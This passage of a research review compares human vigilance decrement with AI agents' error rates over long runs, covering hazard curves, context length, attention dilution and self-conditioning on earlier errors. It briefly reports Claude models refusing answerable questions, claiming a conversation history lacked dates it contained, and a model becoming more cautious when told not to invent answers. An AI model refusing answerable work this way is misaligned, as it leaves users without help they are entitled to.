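Breaks of at least 20 minutes partly reversed the change in caution. Readers recalled more women again afterward, so compulsory breaks could increase false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers decide when to stop.

### Does the laboratory create the decrement?

*In Search of Vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) questions how far the experiments themselves produce the decrement. Psychologists give people a dull display they did not choose to watch, then interpret it as a loss of capacity when they detect fewer signals over time. Hancock suggests that the decline shows people becoming more "invigilant" because they were forced to monitor. He calls the phenomenon iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment.

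The mammogram results fit this argument well. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues note that mammogram readers control their own pace and breaks, can view each image until they decide, and may care about finding cancer for its own sake. Mackworth's observers, by contrast, watched for a signal that vanished at once, and someone else set the length of their sessions.

A study of 22 airport baggage screeners, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe, gives partial support. Some screeners worked their usual 20 minutes, while others could stop when they liked within an hour. Both groups detected a similar share of the simulated threats added to the X-ray images. However, detection declined over time when the workload was high, so choosing when to stop did not always prevent a decline.

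One reply to Hancock is that enforced monitoring also happens outside the laboratory. A wartime Air Force report recorded a decline among working radar operators after 30 minutes of looking for submarines and 45 minutes of looking for aircraft. But the report gave few details of its methods, and a later study that mixed simulated data into the live displays of 16 radar operators found no decline.

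Bosch and colleagues cite driving-simulator studies in which people supervising automated cars became less engaged and responded more slowly to unexpected hazards. In Rann and Almor's *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025), 123 people across two experiments followed a moving target in a driving simulator while responding to a separate stream of signals. Performance on both tasks declined within about 12 minutes, although some measures began to fall earlier than others. Having two tasks did not prevent the decline, but the experimenters set the tasks and their pace, so the results do not show what would happen if people could organise the work themselves.

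Rann and Almor also warn that practice can hide a decline in complex work. Someone still learning a job may improve for a while even as their attention gets worse. An experienced mammogram reader has little left to learn, but could still need a few cases to settle into each session.

These studies show that the decrement matters outside the laboratory, despite Hancock's argument, because automation gives more people the job of monitoring. Hancock himself suggests that new technical environments may create new psychological phenomena. His argument is more convincing against the view that the decline is a fixed human limit that will appear in any long task.

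### Work that resembles an agent's run

Most agent runs are long and varied, and the agent largely sets its own pace, because a file or a test result stays available until the agent takes its next step. None of the human studies covers work with all three features. Interns do long, varied work, but their patients set much of the pace. Mammogram readers control their pace but make the same kind of judgement every time.

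The trials of doctors' hours are the better guide to what can go wrong in long, varied work. They suggest that researchers should separate the length of an agent's run from how much the agent has to keep track of at once, since a long run with many unfinished jobs might fail for the same reason as a trainee with ten patients. The mammogram studies, which are more relevant to self-paced work, give little reason to expect a steep early fall in detections like the one in Mackworth's clock test.

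The job of an agent that monitors a server for rare faults is much more like a radar watch, because events arrive at a pace the agent does not control and nearly all of them are harmless.

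## Whether an agent's error rate per step rises during a run

An agent that watches a server for faults might get worse over the hours, as a radar operator does, or it might have the same small chance of an error at every step. In both cases, a longer run is less likely to be flawless, because every step adds another chance of error. To find out whether the error rate rises, researchers have to compare early steps with late ones, and that comparison can be misleading in several ways.

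### What can imitate or hide a decline

Later steps may simply be harder, as they often are in coding, unless researchers give the agent the same kind of step throughout.

An early error can also make later steps wrong. Suppose an agent keeps a ledger and records a wrong balance at step 5. Every balance it reports afterwards may be wrong, even if the rest of its arithmetic is correct. Wang and colleagues cite a collection of 2,518 runs in which agents seldom noticed their errors, and many runs never recovered from the first one.

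Sinha and colleagues scored each update separately. Researchers can also count only the first error in each run. The failure rate at a given step, which statisticians call the hazard, is then the share of runs without an earlier error that go wrong at that step.

Counting only first errors introduces a different bias, because runs on hard tasks drop out early, leaving mostly runs on easy tasks. Suppose half of all runs have a constant 0.1% chance of failing at each step and the other half have a constant 5% chance.

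| Step | Share of hard runs among those still going | Failure rate among all runs still going |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 28% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The pooled failure rate falls by about four-fifths in 50 steps, although no run has improved. The same bias can hide a real decline in performance. If every run's failure rate doubled steadily over those 50 steps, the pooled rate would still fall, to about 0.4%.

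Late steps also provide less data, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out. If 1,000 runs each have a 5% chance of failing at every step, only about 80 reach step 50, which is too few to reliably tell a failure rate of 5% from one of 8%.

### Success rates on longer tasks

The research organisation METR measures how often AI agents succeed at tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a skilled person needs. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord found that METR's results fitted a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time, which would give every agent a half-life, like a radioactive element. Ord withdrew this idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), because a more flexible curve suggested that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

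Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's success curve cannot establish such a fall. Some tasks are harder per minute than others, and this variation can make a pooled failure rate fall, as in the example above. METR's curve has this form:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

β is the steepness of the curve that relates an agent's chance of success on a task to t, the number of minutes the task takes a person. Zhao assumes that the risk accumulated within a task grows in proportion to t^k, so the failure rate falls during the task if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. Given the right mix of easy and hard tasks, any k equal to or greater than β produces exactly the same curve. A curve with β at 0.8 is therefore compatible with a falling, constant or rising failure rate within each task.

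Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate rises. In Zhao's model, the chance that two independent runs both succeed on a task of length t is S(2^(1/k) × t), where S(t) is the chance that one run succeeds. If the failure rate is constant (k = 1), two attempts at a one-hour task are as risky as one attempt at a two-hour task. If the rate rises (k > 1), the second hour of a long task is riskier than the first, so two one-hour attempts are as risky as one attempt at a task shorter than two hours.

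Zhao applied this method to METR's data, which include Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For the ten strongest models in the newer of METR's two data sets, two attempts at a one-hour task typically carried the same risk of failure as one task of about 86 minutes. Nine of the ten showed clear evidence of a rising failure rate, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

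Even the clearer results depend on the assumption that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. If longer tasks are harder from early on, the failure rate will seem to rise during a task even if it doesn't. Zhao proves that researchers usually cannot detect this problem from data on final success or failure, however many runs they have.

### The same steps in a longer task

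To test the assumption, Zhao gave models a chain of small calculations. Each step multiplied the previous result by one number from a list and added another, and the result was always a single digit. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length.

One model got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the task ended there, but in only 72% when the task continued to step 48. For a second model from 2025, gpt-oss-20b, the gap between tasks of 48 and 96 steps was larger, at 31.5 percentage points. For both models, the largest part of the gap came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. On a success curve, this extra difficulty would look as if it had built up during the run.

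The same caution applies to Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and other models from 2025 repeat one simple operation many times, such as replacing each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. They counted an answer as correct only if every letter was right, and fitted this formula:

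success = exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N−1))

N is the number of repetitions, β₀ is the basic error rate and α sets how quickly the error rate grows with N. If α is 1, the error rate is constant. With β₀ at 0.001 and α at 1.05, a model succeeds on 58% of 50-letter strings and 2% of 80-letter strings. With a constant error rate of 0.001, it would succeed on 95% of the 50-letter strings and 92% of the 80-letter strings.

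Hou and colleagues ruled out a constant error rate for all 19 combinations of model and task they analysed. Success collapsed suddenly as strings got longer, which a mix of easy and hard strings cannot explain, because it would make success fall more slowly. But errors could have become more common either towards the end of each string or throughout any long string, and scores for whole strings do not show which happened.

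Zhao found more direct evidence by comparing the two halves of the same runs. If the failure rate per step on a problem stays constant, the chance of getting 48 steps right is the square of the chance of getting 24 right. Averaged over all the problems, Qwen3-8B's success rate at 48 steps was about 50 percentage points lower than this calculation predicts. For gpt-oss-20b, the success rate at 96 steps was 13 points lower than predicted from its rate at 48.

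When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, with the correct starting value, its error rate returned to the level of an ordinary 24-step task. The later steps were therefore not harder in themselves, and the failure rate rose during the original runs on at least some problems. The new task also had shorter lists and none of the model's earlier reasoning, so the experiment does not show which of these differences mattered. It tested single long answers, without tools or feedback.

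### Mittal's nine models

A study Mittal published in September 2026 comes closer to testing an agent at work. It covers nine models and 10,664 trajectories on four artificial tasks, and a program checked every result. In the first task, the agent kept several account balances up to date. In the second, it followed a variable through a series of assignments, ignoring irrelevant ones. In the third, it applied a sequence of edits to a short string. In the fourth, it used a tool to follow a hidden chain of links, each of which revealed only the next.

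The first three tasks had between 2 and 32 operations. Mittal's budget for the chain task ran out after 16 operations. Per-step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of the long runs to 0.44 in the last third.

Mittal also presented the first three tasks in three ways to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of context length. The slopes below show how much the odds of success fell each time the number of operations doubled.

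| Presentation | Slope | Change in the odds of success per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One operation per turn, full history | −0.44 | −36% |
| One operation per turn, shortened history | −0.69 | −50% |
| All operations in a single prompt | −0.40 | −33% |

Success fell fastest with the shortened history. With a single prompt, it started lower but fell at about the same rate as with the full history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context.

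The models are a weak guide to current agents. The three proprietary ones, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were small and cheap when they came out. The six open ones range from a model with 1.2 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3, a large model from 2024.

Earlier errors may also explain some or all of the fall from 0.58 to 0.44. Mittal reports that the first error usually came about a third of the way through a run and that agents rarely recovered. For example, in a set of 32-step runs, an agent might make no errors in 40% of runs and be wrong from the start in 33%. In the other 27%, it might have a constant 7% chance at each step of making an error that makes every later step wrong too. Average accuracy would then be 0.58 in the first third and 0.44 in the last, as Mittal found, even though the chance of a new error never rises.

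A rising error rate also conflicts with another of Mittal's main findings, that success follows a geometric law, pᵗ, which assumes constant per-step accuracy. This law fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But Mittal compared it only with a straight line and a sudden threshold, so it could fit best of the three and still be wrong. The comparison didn't include a curve in which the error rate rises gradually, which might fit better.

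Results from the chain task suggest that an agent's error rate per step sometimes rises during a run. If the error rate stayed constant, the success rate at 16 links should be about the square of the success rate at 8.

| Model | Success at 8 links | Expected at 16 | Observed at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
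| GPT-4o-mini | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The two largest gaps are hard to explain by chance, even though each figure seems to come from only about 15 runs. But the 8-link and 16-link chains were separate tasks, so the agent may have been less accurate throughout the longer one, as in Zhao's experiment. The small samples also produce some odd results, such as Qwen2.5-7B succeeding on 7% of 4-link chains but 33% of 16-link chains. Mittal writes that eight of the nine models had perfect or near-perfect success with two links, but the published results show seven.

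Mittal's projections for real work need even more caution. Mittal projects 42% success on 8-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks from an average per-step reliability of 0.61, but 0.61 to the eighth power is 0.02, and to the hundredth power it is practically zero. Mittal doesn't explain the calculation, but may have raised each combination's reliability to the eighth or hundredth power and averaged the results. If 40% of combinations had a reliability of 0.995 and the rest 0.35, the average would be 0.61, but this method would project 38% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100.

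If Mittal did this, the figures average a few combinations that almost always succeed with many that almost always fail, so they don't describe any particular agent. They also hold for real work only if a step in it is about as hard as a step in these artificial tasks.

The decline was steeper with a shortened history, but long contexts could still be harmful. Shortening the history removed some of the agent's own earlier work, and Mittal acknowledges that this loss could itself cause errors. A person who lost their notes during a long calculation would also make more mistakes. A better test would keep all the useful information and vary only the amount of irrelevant text.

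### How the types of failure change

Errors might change in kind even if they do not become more frequent. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduce HORIZON, a set of more than 700 tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics, in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks into one, and collected over 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. As tasks grew longer, success fell slowly at first and then sharply. The sharp drop came after very few additions in web browsing and after more in operating systems and databases.

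A language model sorted the failures into seven types, including planning errors, forgetting an instruction that was still in the context, losing information that had dropped out of the context, and building on earlier mistakes. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. On a sample of 40 failures, the model's labels agreed closely with one person's (kappa 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Two people agreed less closely with each other (0.61), so the boundaries between types are not always clear.

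The evidence for a shift is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The main breakdown of failures is by area of work, not by task length. Some types of failure are also more likely in long tasks by definition, because an agent cannot lose information from a context that has not filled up, or build on an earlier mistake at its first step. These failures would become more common with length even if reliability per step stayed the same. The longer tasks also demand more planning.

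Researchers would need to compare failures at early and late steps of the same tasks to see whether an agent's error rate per step rises during a run. Labels for whole runs cannot show when errors happened, because an agent may make the decisive error long before the run fails.

### Long streams of similar items

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) describes a test that is much closer to a human watch. Qwen3-8B received 400 records one at a time, each with a short code and two numbers. For each one, the model had to give the number of records so far, copy the code in capitals and add the two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of the code and sum. About one record in 20 was a duplicate, so they resembled the rare signals in a vigilance task. Serval ran the test 20 times and scored each part of every answer separately.

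| | Before step 200 | After step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed duplicates that first appeared 5 or 40 records earlier | 7 of 120 | 4 of 100 |
| New codes wrongly reported as duplicates | 1 of 3,860 | 39 of 3,740 |
| Errors in the running count | 0 | 0 |

Human observers usually make fewer false alarms as a watch goes on, but the model made far more. These figures give a fall in d′ from about 5.0 to 4.1 and in c from about 0.95 to 0.28, so the model became less sensitive and less conservative about reporting duplicates. The early values are rough because they depend on a single false alarm, but false alarms rose from 1 to 56 when Serval repeated the test on another computer.

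This does not necessarily mean that the model deteriorated, because the task became harder during the run. At step 300, the model had to compare each code with about 300 earlier ones. It also missed a quarter of the duplicates that had first appeared 150 records earlier, but these could occur only late in the run. Serval notes that the experiment cannot separate the effects of time, context length and the number of codes to remember.

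Copying the code and adding the numbers allows a fairer comparison because the work stays the same throughout. The model made copying or addition errors on about 0.4% to 0.5% of steps at every stage. Its error rate after step 200 was 1.3 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 2.3. Performance therefore did not clearly decline on the steps that most resemble a repeated vigilance signal, although the experiment could have missed a substantial decline.

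Accuracy does fall with position in some other tasks. In *Instruction Capacity* (2026), GPT-4o mini replaced words in a long answer according to fixed rules. Its accuracy stayed level at first, then fell in a phase the study calls "fatigue". In that phase, the odds of a correct replacement fell to about one fourteenth each time the word's position doubled. The label describes the shape of the curve and doesn't identify the cause, which could be that later words have more text before them.

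The models scored step by step in these experiments all date from 2025 or earlier. Studies of item streams that include newer models mostly score a single final answer. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on prompts containing up to 2,000 easy items. The models had to do tasks such as classifying film reviews and counting each type. All the models compared could handle each item correctly on its own, but every model's success rate was below 20% at 2,000 items.

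A constant error rate per item could produce a collapse like this, because errors compound. If a model gets one item in 1,250 wrong and any error spoils the total, it will succeed on 85% of sets of 200 items but only 20% of sets of 2,000. Chen and colleagues also asked the cheaper models to label each item before giving a total. Those labels could show whether accuracy falls with an item's position in the set, but the published results group them by model and by the number of items.

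Their later study, *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026), examines the effect of an item's position. Fifteen models each received 2,000 items, 1,100 with one label and 900 with the other, and had to name the more common label. Models usually did best when the items with the more common label came first, and did worse when those items came in the middle or at the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate overall, at 82%, but its accuracy still differed by 40 percentage points between the best and worst arrangements.

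Chen and colleagues also read 222 of the models' reasoning traces that ended in wrong answers. In 72% of them, the model mainly went through items from the beginning and typically stopped within the first 200. If these traces reflect how the models reached their answers, many later items received little or no individual attention. A person who read 200 of 2,000 reviews and then guessed would also do badly on the rest, but a vigilance decrement would not explain errors on reviews the person had never read.

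## How a longer context lowers accuracy

As the record of a run grows, the model has more text to read at each step. If extra text lowers accuracy regardless of its content, the agent's error rate will rise during the run even though the model has not changed. Researchers have mostly tested for this effect by giving a model one long text and asking one question about it.

### How attention spreads over a text

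Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that use a calculation called attention to bring together information from different parts of a text. As Lee (2025), in *Context rot*, explains, the model compares the latest token with every earlier token before it produces a new one. The calculation has four steps:

1. The model turns each token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value.
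2. It multiplies the latest token's query by each token's key, number by number, and adds up the results. The total is a score, and a higher score means a closer match.
3. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. This gives every token a weight, and the weights add up to 1.
4. It averages the values of all the tokens using these weights, so tokens with high weights contribute most to what the model does next.

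Because the weights always add up to 1, every extra token takes some weight from the others. Suppose the answer depends on one token, which scores a points higher than each of N competing tokens, and the competitors all score the same. The weight on the relevant token is:

weight = e^a / (e^a + N)

With a = 8, the weight is 75% when there are 1,000 competing tokens, 23% when there are 10,000 and 3% when there are 100,000. With a weaker match, a = 6, the weight is already down to 29% at 1,000 tokens and 4% at 10,000.

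Real models repeat this calculation in many layers, each with many attention heads that can give weight to different tokens. Training can also increase the differences between scores. Raising a from 8 to 12.6 would restore the weight to 75% at 100,000 tokens. A low weight doesn't necessarily cause a wrong answer, because the contributions of thousands of irrelevant tokens may largely cancel out. The formula shows how extra text could lower accuracy, but it can't predict how much accuracy a particular model will lose.

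Lee describes an experiment by Adobe researchers that fits the idea that a longer context lowers accuracy most when the question only weakly matches the relevant text. They hid a sentence such as "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" in a long text and asked which character had been to Dresden. The question and the sentence share no useful words, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. In a 32,000-token text, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% to 70% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 94% to 48%. Both models date from 2025 or earlier.

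### Position and training

Accuracy can depend on where the relevant text is, as well as on how much text surrounds it. Lee recounts that in late 2023 Greg Kamradt hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park in a long document and asked models about it. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 did worse as the document grew, especially when the sentence was near the middle. Liu and colleagues gave this pattern its usual name, "lost in the middle", the same year.

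Not all newer models lose accuracy in long contexts. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted invented facts into text condensed from Balzac's novels and varied the length of the text and the position of the facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash still found 99% of the facts at a million tokens, wherever they were. Claude Haiku 4.5 found only 68% at 175,000 tokens, and its accuracy on questions that required an inference fell to nearly 50% when the facts were in the middle.

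Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost no accuracy at a million tokens on one test but lost half its accuracy at 32,000 tokens on the Adobe test, probably because the Adobe questions gave it no matching words to look for. Whatever the reason, there is no single context length at which a model starts to fail.

Another possible cause is that models are trained on few very long texts. Many models represent word order by adjusting each attention score according to the distance between the two tokens. If most training texts are short, training includes few examples of connections between tokens that are 100,000 apart. Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, attribute a sudden drop in reading comprehension when texts filled 40% to 50% of the context limit to this shortage, together with poorly represented distances and thinly spread attention. Their evidence is weak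 because they tested only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and used different stories and questions at different lengths, so the questions about longer stories may have been harder.

### Keeping retrieval constant

A model might fail on a long text because it cannot find the relevant passage, or because it finds the passage but uses it badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the second kind of failure in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. They kept the evidence in one piece at the beginning, where models find it most easily. In a separate run, they had the model recite the evidence and the question, and counted any difference from the original as a failure.

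The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two small models from 2024. The table shows how many percentage points Llama's accuracy fell with 30,000 tokens of each kind of filler.

| Task | Accuracy without filler | Essays | Blank spaces | Masked filler | Blank spaces before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 96% | −85 | −48 | −50 | −20 |
| School mathematics | 88% | −12 | −7 | −20 | −7 |
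| Multiple-choice questions | 63% | −24 | −20 | −21 | −19 |
| Writing short programs | 57% | −48 | −32 | −50 | −18 |

The clearest result is on multiple choice, where Llama recited 97% of the problems perfectly both with and without the essays, yet its accuracy was 24 points lower with them. Despite the paper's title, retrieval was not perfect in every case. Llama's perfect recitations fell from 100% to 83% on the addition task, and Mistral's fell from 97% to 69% on multiple choice. A model may also be able to recite a passage when told to, but fail to retrieve it when told only to answer.

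The other columns help separate the possible causes. Essays might distract the model with their content, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. They then masked the filler so that the model could not give it any attention weight. Masking rules out dilution, but accuracy still fell, and on two tasks it fell much further than with blank spaces. The evidence was still far from the question, which could cause errors if such distances were rare in the model's training. Masking might also have lowered accuracy itself, since a large gap in the text is unlike anything in ordinary training.

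In the last column, the spaces came first and the evidence was right next to the question. Distance could no longer explain the loss, but the spaces could still take attention weight. So neither dilution nor distance explains all of the results. Du and colleagues conclude that length does harm by itself, but they did not remove both causes at once, which they could have done by masking the spaces in this arrangement.

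Larger models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on mathematics, 3 on programming, 1 on multiple choice and none on addition. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics. The smallest of these differences may be noise, because Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, and 3 points on the programming test is only five programs out of 164. They also tested a Claude model, but its published scores are identical on two tasks, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

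To reduce the loss, Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant evidence and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on mathematics from 36% to 67%. It also raised accuracy from 71% to 76% without any filler, so a small part of the benefit probably came from the copying itself. GPT-4o gained at most about 4 points on a test that required it to find facts in up to 128,000 tokens of documents.

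### What the extra text contains

*Context Rot*, a July 2025 report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber, describes tests of 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their company, Chroma, sells software that selects relevant text for a model to read, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts work badly. Chroma published its code, so others can check the results.

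In the test most like ordinary use, models answered 306 questions about a user's past conversations. They saw either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version, including models that could reason before answering. But with the long version, the models also had to find the relevant parts, so the gap is not due to length alone.

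Many of the Claude models' failures were refusals to answer. When Claude Sonnet 4 was asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting some tomatoes, it replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did. This resembles an observer in a vigilance task who has a high criterion for reporting a signal. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili produced a similar change in GPT-5 mini by telling it not to make up answers. At the maximum context length, this instruction lowered the share of facts it found from 89% to 72% and raised its score for avoiding invented answers from 73% to 90%. Some of the apparent loss of ability in a long context may therefore be caution.

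Hong and colleagues also added distractors, which are sentences that nearly answer the question. If the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, for example, a distractor might give a professor's advice. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew as the context got longer. Distractors may lower accuracy by taking attention weight from the right token. Under the attention formula, four near matches with an advantage of 7 would cut that token's weight from 75% to 36%, even with only 1,000 other tokens.

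All 18 models did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. The amount of text was the same, so length cannot explain the difference. Hong and colleagues do not know the cause.

In another experiment, models had to copy out a word repeated up to 10,000 times, with one different word somewhere in the series. Accuracy fell as the series grew, but the models also had to write more, which gave them more chances to make an error. In one long attempt, Qwen3-8B stopped copying and wrote "I need to chill out" and that it was going to "get some fresh air". A model can produce sentences that sound like a tired person because people write such sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro went off task in the same kind of test, writing strings of hyphens and fragments of words.

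### When an agent has more to read

Agents collect their context gradually, by using tools. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gave agents 15 kinds of office task and varied the amount of material to search. In one task, the agent had to find every final exam in a university's course system and email, then list them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stayed the same while the relevant material grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each model made 75 attempts at each size.

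| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 60% | 39% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 40% | 21% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 61% | 11% | 7% |

The declines in these late-2025 models are large, but more material can mean more work, which gives more chances for one mistake to fail the whole task. If each 8,000 tokens carried the 4% risk of failure that Claude Opus 4.5 faced in the smallest version, compounding alone would reduce its success to 52% at 128,000 tokens and 27% at 256,000. The observed figures are lower, but compounding could account for much of the fall. The same calculation fails for GPT-5.2, predicting less than 1% success at 128,000 tokens, so the risk does not simply grow in proportion to the material.

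Claude Opus 4.5 also exceeded its context limit of 200,000 tokens. Its runs on the 128,000-token tasks averaged 433,000 tokens, so the harness had to cut the oldest text and the agent had to look things up again. GPT-5.2's runs averaged 141,000 tokens, well within its limit of 400,000, so lost text is a less likely explanation for its decline.

Zeng and colleagues found that agents did not search much harder once the material exceeded about 96,000 tokens. One agent had to find certain products in a shop's catalogue. It read the first 100 products, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. Another correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. The second error is closer to what Du and colleagues studied, because the agent had already found the right number.

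Agents did better when they could write code that called the tools and returned only the final result. At 128,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 39% to 49% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 11% to 24%. The code kept long tool outputs out of the context, but it could also go through every page of a catalogue without stopping early, so the shorter context may not explain all of the improvement.

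### Current models

Scores on long-context tests have risen quickly since these experiments. In September 2025, Mai and Attia could still choose many tests for *HELM Long Context* on which recent models had plenty of room to improve. One widely used test, MRCR v2, includes several similar requests in a long conversation and has the model reproduce the reply to a particular one. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) lists March scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, 37% for GPT-5.4 and 25% for Gemini 3 Pro on the version with eight such requests, at or near a million tokens. By September, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74% and GPT-6 Astra 96% on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra scored 100% on texts half that length. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long contexts.

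A model can reproduce a passage and still reason badly about it, as Llama's multiple-choice results show. Models do worse on long texts when the task is harder. The GraphWalks test gives a model a long list of links between points. Agentpedia reports that on texts of a million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 when it had to find the points that link directly to a given point. When it had to explore outwards from a point, it scored 79.4, down from 91.1 on texts of 256,000 tokens. The longer texts contain a larger network to explore, so some of that drop comes from the extra work.

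Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5, a related model, as staying focused "across millions of tokens" in long tasks. Its normal context limit is one million tokens, so it cannot have the full text of such a run in context at once, and its success depends partly on its notes and on what the harness keeps. None of these tests measures whether a current model's accuracy per step falls as its own record of a run grows.

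### A loss without time on task

In most of these experiments, the model gave a single answer. Llama, for example, had done no earlier work when it failed to add three numbers after 30,000 tokens of essays. A vigilance decrement cannot appear on the first signal. A closer human comparison is searching for a sentence in a long book, which is harder than searching a short letter even for a well-rested reader.

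The two kinds of decline can look alike during an agent's run. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens that compete with the original instruction, and the instruction has an advantage of 8. Its attention weight would be 75% after one step, 23% after ten and 3% after a hundred. The weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly, as Mackworth's detection rates did. But a new agent given the same 100,000 tokens before its first step would start at 3%.

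Researchers can separate the effect of context length from the effect of time by giving a model a long text at the start of one run and letting a text of the same length build up gradually in another. The texts would also have to match in content, because the record of a real run contains the agent's own errors and, as Mittal's results with shortened histories suggest, information that later steps need.

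## How an agent's earlier errors and failed attempts affect later steps

The record of a long run may contain many of the agent's own mistakes. To separate the effect of these mistakes from the effect of the record's length, Sinha and colleagues gave models records of equal length and changed only how many answers were wrong.

### Keeping a running sum

At the start of each run, the experimenters gave a model a dictionary in which each of 100 five-letter words stood for a whole number between −99 and 99. They then gave it one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number, add it to the total so far and reply with the new total. If the total was 57 and the next word was "doubt", which stood for −64, the right reply was −7. Because the experimenters supplied both the dictionary and the order of the words, the model needed no outside knowledge and no plan.

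Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models from 2025, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per step, it would have completed them in 86% of runs. Accuracy on single turns also fell as runs went on, so the compounding of a constant error rate explains only part of the failures.

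Models stayed almost perfect over long series when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. Accuracy fell slowly when the experimenters supplied the numbers and the model only had to keep a running total, and it fell faster when the model had to look up the numbers as well.

### Rewriting the history

The model's only record of earlier turns was the text in its context, so the experimenters could write that text themselves. The main experiment had four steps:

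1. They wrote a history of the task in the usual format, putting their own answers where the model's would have been.
2. They made a chosen share of those answers wrong.
3. They gave the model this history and asked for the next total, at turn 100.
4. They repeated this with different shares of wrong answers and compared the model's accuracy at turn 100.

If a model is less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when its history is completely correct, the cause is probably the context-length effect, since the history contains no errors to imitate. Any further loss of accuracy as the share of wrong answers rises is due to self-conditioning, because the histories are equally long and differ only in their answers.

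The experiments showed both a context-length effect and self-conditioning. With a correct history, larger models lost less accuracy, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still nearly perfect at turn 100. But these three models became less accurate as the experimenters added errors to the history. Greater size largely removed the context-length effect, at least over 100 turns, but it did not remove self-conditioning.

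Invented errors may not affect later steps in the same way as real ones. In a real run, a model might make several similar mistakes close together.

### Why a history of errors could cause more errors

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token of existing text. In such text, a page that already has several wrong sums is more likely than an error-free page to have a mistake in the next sum, so a model that is good at continuing text should make more errors after a record of errors. Sinha and colleagues relate this to in-context learning, which is learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. A model may treat its own earlier answers as further examples. Larger models are better at learning from context, which could be why their size did not prevent this effect.

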